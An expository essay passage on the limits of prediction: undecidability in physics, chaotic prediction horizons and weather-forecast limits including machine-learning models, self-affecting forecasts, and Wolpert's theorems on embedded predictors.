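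Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2024) show in *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* that the gap problem remains undecidable when the interactions stay the same under a 90-degree rotation of the grid, at least if particles can interact in groups of four. Many realistic models have this symmetry. There was some reason to hope it would help, since it makes a related tiling problem much easier. It is still unknown whether the gap problem becomes decidable for simple, realistic materials.

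### Deadlines and single cases

As with the halting problem, none of these theorems applies to a question about a stated date, provided that the rule is computable and the starting description is exact and finite. For Moore's particle starting at x = 0.122 and y = 0.21, computing a million bounces takes a million rounds of easy arithmetic. But whether the particle will ever reach a given place is undecidable in general. If it will, a program can confirm this by simulating the motion until the particle arrives. If it won't, the simulation continues forever, and there is no general method for determining that it will never end.

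Perales-Eceiza and colleagues conclude that an undecidable problem must involve an infinity somewhere, such as infinitely many particles or infinite precision. They regard undecidability as a feature of the idealised mathematical model, not of the physical system. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a wave equation for which computable starting conditions lead to a solution that is not computable. This seems to contradict the rule about stated times, but the starting conditions give the height of a wave at every point of space, which takes infinitely many numbers to specify.

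The theorems also concern classes of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer, but we may not know which. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a program leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. One of these is that the axioms are consistent. Tachikawa describes a program that goes through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, no proof from them can show whether the program stops. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson have written out a similar machine with 7,910 states.

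There is therefore a starting position in Moore's box for which the standard axioms are not enough to prove whether the particle ever reaches the marked region. This limits forecasting much less than it seems to, because nearly all mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent and so would confidently predict that the particle never reaches it.

Replacing the infinite quantity with a large finite one makes the question decidable, but it often remains very hard. For example, physicists can describe the state of a row of quantum particles compactly, though some descriptions of this form do not correspond to any possible state. Checking whether a description is valid for rows of every length is undecidable, and checking it for a row of given length is NP-hard. Tachikawa uses this kind of difficulty to answer Emiliano Ippoliti and Sergio Caprara, who argued in a 2021 philosophical analysis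 that the spectral gap theorem is meaningless because finite systems are computable. A general state of 300 particles with two levels each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers to write down, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason not to treat "computable" as "predictable in practice", but the obstacle for finite systems is the amount of computation, not undecidability.

### Noise and limited memory

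Real systems are also subject to small random disturbances. Suppose that each bounce in Moore's box shifts the particle at random by about a micrometre. A floor one metre wide then has about a million distinguishable positions in each direction, or 10¹² in all, so the particle's position can store about 40 bits. The particle's next position depends only on its current one and on chance, so a table of the probabilities of moving from each position to every other is enough to calculate how often the particle will visit each part of the floor in the long run.

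In 2012 Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved that, for systems confined to a bounded region, even a little random noise makes long-run averages computable when no program could compute them without it. Noise therefore makes the long-run statistics easier to predict, even though it makes the next few bounces harder to predict. In 2015 Braverman, Rojas and Jonathan Schneider traced the effect to memory, which they defined as the most information a system can carry from one moment to the next. They argued that predicting the long-run behaviour of a system with limited memory is tractable, and proved an explicit bound for noisy systems with finitely many coordinates.

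These theorems give averages and probabilities, whereas Moore's question is about the fate of one exact path. With noise, however, there is no longer one exact path to predict. If the random shifts can be of any size, the particle will eventually reach the region with probability 1, because each bounce has at least some small chance of taking it there. A forecaster would then want to know how long it is likely to take.

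Noise does not always have this effect. The computer scientist Peter Gács showed that a cellular automaton can compute reliably even if every cell has a small chance of error at every step. The cells organise themselves into groups that correct their members' errors. These groups form larger groups, which correct the rarer errors that the smaller ones miss, and so on without limit. The version he published in 2001 needs only a single row of cells. It is again undecidable whether such an automaton is likely ever to signal that its program has stopped.

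The two sets of results are compatible because Gács's row of cells is infinite. Once noise has blurred the fine digits, a bounded system with a few coordinates has nowhere to store an ever longer tape, but an infinite row can always use more cells. Noise therefore does not remove undecidability by itself, but it does when memory is also limited, as it is in any device people could build.

Nobody knows how noise affects most of the quantum results. One exception is a game in which two players who cannot communicate share entangled particles and answer a referee's questions. Suppose it is certain that the players can either win with a probability as close to 1 as they like or win at most half the time. Without noise, no program can always tell which is true. In 2023 Dong and colleagues showed that a certain kind of noise in the particles makes the problem decidable, although solving it may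 still take an enormous amount of computing. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues name the behaviour of materials above absolute zero as an important open case, because heat causes noise in every real material.

### The claim that the universe cannot be a simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, go much further and argue from undecidability that "our universe is definitely not a simulation". They assume that a final theory of physics would consist of a finite set of consistent axioms that cover arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in the language of this theory would have no proof. They take these statements to include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They infer that no algorithm can generate everything that is true of the universe, so reality must contain something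 non-algorithmic. Since every simulation is an algorithm, they reason, none could reproduce the universe completely.

*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short comment written as a personal project, identifies the main mistake. Gödel's theorem limits what one can prove about a system, but a computer does not have to prove anything about a system to run it. In the Game of Life, whether a pattern will ever settle down is undecidable, yet any laptop can compute the next step. Simulating a universe would require only computing each next step. The same reply applies to the undecidable spectral gaps and equilibrium problems that Faizal and colleagues cite as evidence, because simulating a block of material step by step does not require working out how an infinitely large block would behave.

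Faizal and colleagues also give no derivation that turns one of Gödel's unprovable statements, which are about whole numbers, into a fact about a black hole. They also misstate a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The theorem limits proofs that a particular string of digits has no short description, but they present it as showing that every statement too complex to describe briefly is undecidable. A counterexample is an equation with the same random billion-digit number written out on both sides, which has no short description but is trivial to prove.

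This view relies on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose to show that some understanding goes beyond algorithms. They argue that human mathematicians can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. But a mathematician can see only that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent, and a program can prove this conditional claim from the same axioms.

*Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not prevent physicists from axiomatising an individual physical theory, because they can always choose other axioms from which a missing result follows. This works for any particular result they need, but it does not produce a complete theory, because the theorem also applies to the new axioms.

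Redden does not show that the universe can be simulated. Simulating it would require the laws of nature to be computable, which nobody has proved. Ruling out simulation would require finding a physical process that solves an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and no one has observed one.

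## The view that imperfect measurement, not computing, sets the limit

Someone with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of a system's rule would still have to measure its starting state. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that measurement errors are enough to rule out detailed long-range weather forecasts. He explained that if observations cannot show which of several similar states of the atmosphere is the true one, there is no basis for saying which of their different futures will happen (Lorenz 1975). How soon those futures diverge depends on how fast small errors grow.

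### The prediction horizon

If two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, the distance between them grows exponentially on average. As long as it remains small, the distance δ(t) after time t is about δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent. More exactly, λ is the value that (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) approaches over long times when δ₀ is infinitesimally small.

A forecast fails when its error exceeds the permitted error Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

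T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurement makes δ₀ smaller, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ₀. Measuring ten times more accurately adds 2.3/λ to the horizon, however good the measurement already was. If errors double every day, each tenfold improvement adds 3.3 days.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the prediction horizon for an idealised ball that bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius of R = 2 cm, and the gaps between them are L = 5 cm long.

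Suppose the ball could take either of two parallel paths towards a disc of radius R, a tiny distance db apart. A path aimed a distance b to one side of the disc's centre hits the surface at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ. The tilts at the two points of impact therefore differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths leave the disc at an angle of at least 2db/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disc, L = 5 cm away, they are at least 2L/R = 5 times as far apart as before.

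Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so if one path hits the centre of the next disc, the other misses it. With λ = ln 5 ≈ 1.6 per bounce and a permitted error of 2 cm, the horizon formula also gives about 12 bounces (T ≈ 11.9). Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately would add only about four bounces (ln 1000/ln 5).

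Heninger claims that 12 bounces is a limit for any intelligence, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain when its position is more precise. But the principle is much less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at one metre per second, the minimum error at the first disc is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. In the ideal game, that would put the horizon at about 22 bounces, only ten more than Heninger's limit. In a real game, the rough surfaces of the discs and the vibration of their atoms would spoil the forecast much sooner.

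Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the planets' positions grow very slowly. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that they grow about tenfold every ten million years in the inner solar system. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the sun, after 100 million years. Three bodies that attract each other by gravity can be far less predictable. Tjarda Boekholt and colleagues studied trios of massive black holes that start at rest. They estimated in 2020 that up to 5 per cent of cases would require a precision finer than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, to follow the motion accurately enough to run it backwards to the start.

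### Many digits, little work

Chaos makes it hard to measure a system well enough to predict it, but does not necessarily make its future hard to compute. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Errors double at every step, so the rule is chaotic, with λ = ln 2. In binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right. The number after a million steps therefore begins with the starting number's 1,000,001st digit, and anyone who knew that digit could make the forecast without calculating. But someone who has measured the starting number to 30 binary digits, an accuracy of about one part in a billion, knows nothing about the number after 30 steps.

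There is no such trick for the pinball, but predicting its path still takes little computation. Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so each further bounce requires 0.7 more decimal digits of the starting position. To predict a thousand bounces, a computer needs about 700 digits and has to do a thousand rounds of fairly simple arithmetic with them, which takes a laptop a moment. In general, the number of digits needed grows in proportion to the number of bounces t, and the work grows no faster than about t³ with ordinary long multiplication, but the measurement error has to shrink by a factor of 5ᵗ.

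This is almost the reverse of Rule 30, where the only difficulty is the calculation. In weather forecasting, measurement and calculation are both difficult. More detailed measurements help only if the computer model has a fine enough grid to use them.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

If the ball in the pinball game obeyed classical physics exactly, a forecaster with good enough measurements could predict its motion as far ahead as they wanted. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids have a finite prediction horizon that better measurements cannot extend. He concluded that nobody could tell such a fluid from one governed partly by chance, even though its equations are deterministic.

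The argument depends on how eddies of different sizes affect each other. A turbulent flow contains large eddies, smaller eddies within them, and so on. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives a formula for the time an eddy takes to turn over. If the energy of the eddies is proportional to k⁻ⁿ, where the wavenumber k is larger for smaller eddies, this time is proportional to k^((n−3)/2). In three-dimensional turbulence n is about 5/3, so the exponent is about −2/3, and an eddy half as large takes about 63 per cent as long to turn over.

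Lorenz assumed that an error in eddies of one size makes eddies twice as large unpredictable within about one turnover time of the larger ones, as *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* explains. Suppose the largest eddies turn over in a day. If the forecaster has measured everything except the eddies half as large, the forecast for the largest ones lasts about a day. If the forecaster has measured those too and is missing only the eddies a quarter as large, the error first has to spread to the half-sized eddies, which takes another 0.63 days. Measuring the quarter-sized eddies adds 0.40 days, and measuring the next size down adds 0.25. However many smaller sizes the forecaster measures, the forecast never lasts longer than 1/(1 − 0.63), or 2.7 days.

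| Largest eddies not measured, relative to the largest in the flow | Horizon if n = 5/3 (days) | Horizon if n = 3 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 2.03 | 3 |
| 1/32 | 2.43 | 5 |
| 1/1,024 | 2.68 | 10 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 2.70 | 20 |

The last column shows that the result depends on how the energy is distributed. When n = 3, eddies of all sizes take the same time to turn over, so every halving adds a full day and there is no upper limit. In the atmosphere, n is close to 3 for the largest motions and close to 5/3 for those smaller than about 400 km. The large motions add a few equal delays to a sum that converges, so the total is still finite.

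*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* tries to correct a weakness in Lorenz's own model. Lorenz used the equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for n = 5/3, although the natural value for such a flow is 3. In the generalised model, two-dimensional flow with n = 3 has no finite horizon, but another simplified flow, whose natural value is 5/3, does. This helps to explain why *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), which also uses two-dimensional equations, concludes, contrary to Lorenz, that interactions among many scales can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

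Nobody has proved that the exact equations of fluid motion lead to a finite horizon. According to *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, a proof either way would earn the million-dollar prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a related problem about these equations. In a real fluid, viscosity limits how small eddies can be. Near the ground, the smallest eddies in the air are about half a millimetre across and turn over in about a fiftieth of a second. If a forecaster had measured all of them, the remaining errors would grow exponentially, and more accurate measurement could in principle extend the horizon without limit. But errors grow so fast at this scale that measuring a thousand times more accurately would add about one second.

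The review *Predictability* notes that a large Lyapunov exponent does not prevent long-term prediction of a turbulent flow's large scales. The smallest eddies largely determine the exponent, because errors grow fastest there. The simple horizon formula would therefore suggest that wind is unpredictable after a few seconds at most. The large scales stay predictable for longer because small eddies cannot produce errors larger than their own motion, and these errors take time to spread to larger eddies.

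### Noise from molecules

Even if a forecaster could measure every eddy, the random motion of molecules would keep adding errors. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, calculated how this noise affects air near the ground. In their equations, the noise has a strength of about 10⁻³⁹ in units based on the largest eddies, which are a kilometre across. Physicists would normally ignore noise this weak.

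A full simulation of such a flow is far beyond present computers, so Bandak and colleagues used a shell model, which represents all the eddies of one size by a single complex number and lets eddies interact only with others of similar size. They ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the random noise. The runs diverged first in the smallest eddies and then in larger and larger ones.

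For eddies larger than about 10 cm, the runs stopped agreeing after about 3.4 turnover times, fairly close to the rough estimate of 2.7 from Lorenz's sum. For the air in the example, the fitted formula gives about two seconds for an eddy the size of a coffee mug and about 17 minutes for one a kilometre across. These times hardly depended on the strength of the noise, whereas in ordinary chaos weaker noise would have made them longer.

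If the result holds for real air, perfect instruments could not extend the horizon either, since the noise would continue after the measurement. But the shell model leaves out the shapes and positions of eddies, and the simulations started from special states that already contained motion at all scales. Bandak and colleagues say their conclusion about real fluids depends on confirmation with the full equations.

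### How far ahead weather can be forecast

Forecasters often judge a weather model by the pressure pattern about five kilometres above the ground. They compare the predicted departures from the seasonal average with the observed ones, and call the forecast useful as long as the correlation is at least 0.6. By this standard, the best forecasts were useful for about seven days in the late 1980s and about ten days by 2018, according to *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019).

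Zhang and colleagues estimated how much forecasts could still improve with better measurement. They used the operational model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to make sets of ten forecasts from slightly different starting states. The differences were as large as the present uncertainty about the atmosphere in one series, and a tenth as large in the other. After 10 to 12 days, the forecasts in the first series were no more alike than random days of the same season. In the second series, this took 14 to 15 days.

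In the second series, little agreement remained after 15 days. For example, the unperturbed forecast for 8 January 2016 missed a cold spell in northern Europe. The same model, started with a tiny change, predicted slightly warm weather there and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned out to be normal or a little above.

If errors double about once a day, the ordinary horizon formula also predicts that a tenfold improvement adds about three days. The two explanations differ over the next tenfold improvement. Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with the equation dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε), where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term aε gives exponential growth. The constant b represents errors arising from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, and it does not shrink when measurements improve. Because b dominates when ε is very small,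 the fitted equation implies that reducing the initial error almost to nothing would add perhaps only hours to the horizon.

The limit of about two weeks applies to large weather systems. The limit was less than ten days for structures smaller than 1,000 km, and less than three days for those smaller than 200 km. Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of forecasts on a second model with a finer grid, but the results were similar. All these estimates depend on the models representing the growth of errors correctly, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from nearly the same state.

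Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were in the large-scale patterns. They suggest that such errors, rather than errors spreading from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts. This does not contradict Lorenz, because his mechanism becomes the main limit only after large-scale errors are much smaller than they are today.

### A useful forecast for 27 days, in hindsight

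*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit most directly. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, and searched for starting states from which it would have correctly predicted the weather of 2020. For each forecast, they ran GraphCast, compared the result with the actual weather, calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process hundreds of times.

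The method worked for all 732 starting times. It reduced the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and its changes to the starting states were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, calculated with more digits, GraphCast remained useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim argue that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, and that small-scale errors may therefore affect the large scales only weakly.

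The search used data on the following weeks' weather, so it could not have produced a forecast. Some of its changes to the starting states must also have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes instead of correcting errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved states to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21 per cent at four days, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the improved data, which may explain some of the difference.

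Even if the starting states were right, they could hardly be found by measurement. Vonich and Hakim report that small errors in GraphCast double about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, extending useful forecasts from 10 days to 27 would require starting data about 130,000 (2¹⁷) times as accurate as today's. They also tried adding the average of all their changes to each starting state, which does not require a separate search for each day, but this reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent.

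Whether such a long horizon exists even in principle depends on whether GraphCast correctly represents how very small errors grow. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested GraphCast and five other learned models, including one that combines a neural network with physical equations. Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" to mean Lorenz's finite horizon, not just sensitivity to the starting state. They changed the starting state by a thousandth of its present uncertainty and compared the results with those of ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of the atmosphere.

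In the most detailed version of the ICON weather model, the variance between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. In a less detailed version, each improvement in the starting data extended the forecast horizon by less, up to a limit of 12 to 13 days by Selz and Craig's measure. Some of the learned models, including Pangu-Weather, showed no fast growth and no limit. Others, including GraphCast, showed fast growth, but it had little to do with rain and came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. For two of the models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor. They conclude that conventional models are more reliable on this question.

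In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the slow growth of errors. They trained networks on a simple system that Lorenz devised, with 8 slow variables standing for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones standing for small-scale processes. A network that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well, but its Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small. A network with the same design that saw all the variables at every time step reproduced the fast growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

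The same thing happened with Pangu-Weather, which uses separate networks for different time steps. Small errors grew slowly in the network that advances the weather by 24 hours at a time, which gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. They grew much faster in the one-hour network, which gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small-scale processes on large ones, but not how those processes amplify errors.

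They also trained networks to calculate yesterday's weather from today's, and then to continue further into the past. These backward calculations remained useful for 6.5 days. In the real atmosphere this should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase differences that a backward calculation would have to restore. A network can therefore forecast well even if the system it has learned is much more predictable than the atmosphere.

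These findings make GraphCast's success much weaker evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is. They do not prove that the two-week limit is right, because that limit also comes from models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn against treating a network as wrong just because it disagrees with a conventional model. Running Vonich and Hakim's starting states in a conventional model with a fine grid would be a stronger test of their claim, and they mention this as a possible next step.

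### What remains predictable

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can still predict averages and probabilities. For almost every starting number, half the values the doubling rule produces in the long run are below 0.5, even though nobody can predict whether a particular distant value will be. Similarly, nobody can predict the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

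Weather services estimate probabilities by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from different starting states, all compatible with the measurements. If 30 of 50 forecasts show rain on Saturday, the estimated probability of rain is about 60 per cent. Averaging the forecasts also cancels some of their random errors. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 study by Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher in which ensemble forecasts had some skill up to about 23 days ahead, well beyond the limit for a single forecast.

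Astronomers use the same method to make predictions over billions of years. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated about 2,500 futures of the solar system, changing Mercury's starting position by less than a millimetre from one run to the next. In about 1 per cent of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated within five billion years that it could collide with Venus or the sun. No one can say whether this will happen, but the probability is a useful prediction.

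Bandak and colleagues found that probabilities can stay the same when the cause of the uncertainty changes. In their shell model, two kinds of molecular noise led to the same distribution of velocities within a few turnover times. A forecaster would not need to know the details of the noise to calculate that distribution.

An ensemble gives reliable probabilities only if its forecasts spread apart as fast as the real possibilities do. If errors grow too slowly in a model, its forecasts agree for too long and the ensemble is overconfident. Selz and Craig see no sign that this harms current neural-network forecasts, because present measurement errors are large and the networks reproduce the growth of large errors fairly well. The defect would matter if measurement errors fell to about a tenth of their present size, where Selz and Craig estimate that error growth from small scales begins to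 dominate.

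## The view that no predictor can fully predict a world it is part of

A forecast of an election or a bank failure, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome by changing what people do. In some cases this makes an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose a computer has to predict whether a lamp will be on at noon, and must show its prediction on a screen one minute earlier. A camera reads the screen, and a switch turns the lamp off if the prediction is "on" and turns it on if the prediction is "off". The prediction will be wrong no matter how fast the computer is, even if it has an exact description of how the lamp works.

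The lamp does the opposite of what the computer predicts, just as the program D does the opposite of what H predicts in the halting problem. But the lamp doesn't need an infinite tape or unlimited time, and a hobbyist could build one in an afternoon.

### From Popper to embedded predictors

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine that obeys classical physics cannot answer every question about its own future, partly because any information it receives about its own state changes that state. Donald MacKay applied a similar argument to people in 1960. If a brain scientist predicts what a woman will choose and she believes the prediction, her belief alters her brain, so a prediction that would have been correct had she not heard it may be wrong. MacKay concluded that there is no complete description of her future that she would be right to accept whatever she does.

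Michael Scriven claimed in 1965 that keeping a prediction secret does not help the predictor. Someone who wants to avoid being predicted, and who has the same data and computing power as the predictor, can work out the prediction and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that Scriven's assumptions contradict each other. The predictor has to reproduce the avoider's calculation, which reproduces the predictor's. Each needs more time than the other, so they cannot both finish.

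In 2010, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguished between external and embedded predictors. An external predictor, like Laplace's intelligence, observes the universe without affecting it. In a deterministic universe, it could work out that the computer will show "on" and that the lamp will be off. An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts, and its predictions can affect what it is predicting. Rummens and Cuypers concluded that determinism makes the future predictable in principle to an external predictor but not to an embedded one.

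The lamp argument shows only that the computer cannot correctly predict the lamp's state if the lamp receives the prediction in advance. If the computer prints its prediction on paper and someone locks the paper in a drawer, the prediction can be right every day. The computer can also publish a correct conditional forecast that the lamp will be off if the screen shows "on" and on if it shows "off".

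### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Few people respond to a forecast by doing exactly the opposite. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, independently, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a published forecast can be correct if behaviour responds to it continuously, meaning a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

For example, suppose some voters like to back the winner, and a party's share of the vote is 0.4 + 0.2f, where f is the share in the published forecast. If a pollster publishes 0.4, the party gets 0.48. Publishing 0.48 would give 0.496, and publishing 0.496 would give 0.4992. The forecast is correct if f = 0.4 + 0.2f, which gives f = 0.5.

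The general proof for a single share of the vote starts from the fact that the result cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. If the result changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must therefore match the result it produces. Grunberg and Modigliani extended this to several quantities with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged.

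The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but to find it the pollster also has to know how voters respond. If the pollster thinks the coefficient is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the published forecast will be 0.4/0.9, or about 44.4 per cent, and the party will get 48.9 per cent. This error of about 4.4 points is still smaller than the eight-point error from ignoring the effect and publishing 40 per cent.

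There may also be more than one correct forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, described a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. A forecast of failure would come true, and so might a forecast of survival. A forecaster who aims only to be accurate has no reason to prefer one to the other, although the choice may decide what happens to the bank.

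The lamp has no correct forecast because its response to the forecast switches abruptly between on and off. Letting the computer announce a probability p that the lamp will come on does not necessarily help. If the lamp comes on with probability 1 − p, then p = 0.5 is correct. But if the lamp always comes on when p is below 0.5 and stays off otherwise, every value of p is wrong.

### Wolpert's inference devices

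The physicist David Wolpert proved the most general theorems about predictors that are part of the world they predict. He calls earlier arguments in philosophy quite informal, and says that control engineering already refutes the claim that a prediction cannot account for the effect of someone learning it. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he starts from the fact that a predictor's input and output are part of the history of the universe.

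Let U be the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow. An inference device consists of two functions on U. The setup X is how someone has prepared the device, including its program and data. The conclusion Y is its answer, which is 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". The only requirement is that the device answers "yes" in some histories and "no" in others.

The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value of the quantity, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history that contains the setup. For example, a device that infers whether it will rain in Paris tomorrow needs one setup for "Will it rain?" and another for "Will it stay dry?"

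No device can infer everything. In particular, it cannot infer its own conclusion, because this would require a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Will your answer be 'no'?" If the device answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no".

Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other.

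1. Some setup of device 1 correctly answers "Will device 2 say 'yes'?" It guarantees that Y₁ = Y₂.
2. Some setup of device 2 correctly answers "Will device 1 say 'no'?" It guarantees that Y₂ = −Y₁.
3. Because the setups are compatible, some history contains both of them. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is either 1 or −1.

The theorem allows one device to infer the other, but the two cannot infer each other. In Scriven's story, either the predictor or the avoider may succeed, but not both.

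A device strongly infers another if it can fix the other's setup at any value and correctly answer any question about the resulting conclusion. Similarly, a universal machine can run any program on any input. Wolpert proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are not independent. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others.

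A limit also applies to devices that are sometimes wrong. Suppose two devices each have two equally likely setups, and each device's setup is independent of the other's. If accuracy is scored from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right, the product of the two devices' accuracies is at most 1/4. For instance, both devices can score 1/2 if each can always predict whether the other will output "yes" but has to guess when asked whether the other will output "no".

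These limits do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of computers. Wolpert's earlier paper *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* points out that they hold even for an infinitely fast computer, and even if someone has loaded the correct answer into it beforehand. The theorems also cover devices that measure the present or remember the past, since the definitions do not mention the order of events.

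But we can learn little about any particular forecast from theorems this general. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there is a possible device that infers it. The questions a given device cannot answer correctly involve its own answers, or those of a device that can infer it, and few forecasts are about either. Wolpert writes that Laplace was wrong, but only in a limited sense. The intelligence Laplace imagined is outside the universe, so the theorems do not apply to it.

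### A computer that simulates its own universe

These theorems do not rule out a computer simulating the universe that contains it, even though the simulation would have to include the computer, which is running the simulation, and so on forever. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that such a simulation is possible if the laws of the universe are computable and the universe can contain a universal computer. He does not claim that our universe meets these conditions.

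The proof uses Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can be written to obtain its own text and calculate with it, so the program does not need to contain a complete copy of itself, with another copy inside that one. Wolpert shows that, for any chosen time, some program computes the state of the entire universe at that time, including the computer's own state.

In one simple example of his, a computer has to find the state of the universe at noon. It stores a description of everything outside it at eleven o'clock, then cuts itself off and only counts seconds until noon. Its own state at noon is easy to work out, because it consists of the stored description and the reading of the counter. After noon, the computer uses a copy of the description to calculate the state of the rest of the universe at noon. When it finishes, its memory holds the state of the whole universe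 at noon.

Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating. In a more elaborate version, the computer runs continuously and produces a series of such states, each one after the moment it describes.

The delay is unavoidable because, if the computer had finished by noon, its memory at noon would contain a complete description of that same memory, plus at least one bit about the rest of the universe. That description would be longer than the memory that holds it. Self-simulation can therefore give an exact account of a past moment, but never a complete forecast. The proof does not rule out early forecasts of part of the universe, such as the position of the moon.

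### A model smaller than the world

A predictor's size limits what it can predict, even if it has plenty of time. A memory of m bits can be in 2ᵐ different states. If the world has more possible states than this, at least two of them must correspond to the same memory state, and the predictor cannot tell them apart. This limit applies to any predictor that is only part of its world, unless the rest of the world is so constrained that it adds no further possible states.

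Compression helps if the world is regular. The rule, the starting row and the step number completely describe even the millionth row of Rule 90. Most possible states have no such short description. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies a learning agent that is a finite pattern inside a universal system such as the Game of Life. To predict one cell in the Game of Life k steps ahead, the agent may need to know all (2k + 1)² cells that could influence it. An agent that can store a million cells can therefore be sure of predicting an irregular pattern only 499 steps ahead, however fast it computes.

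Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent that is part of the world it predicts should keep learning instead of settling on a fixed model, because it has to keep choosing what to represent with its limited memory. They prove this for agents whose goal is to behave in ways that are increasingly complex but still predictable from their own experience. An agent with a narrower goal may not need to keep learning. For example, a small fixed model is enough for an agent that only predicts eclipses.

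### Ideal predictors that do not fit into their own worlds

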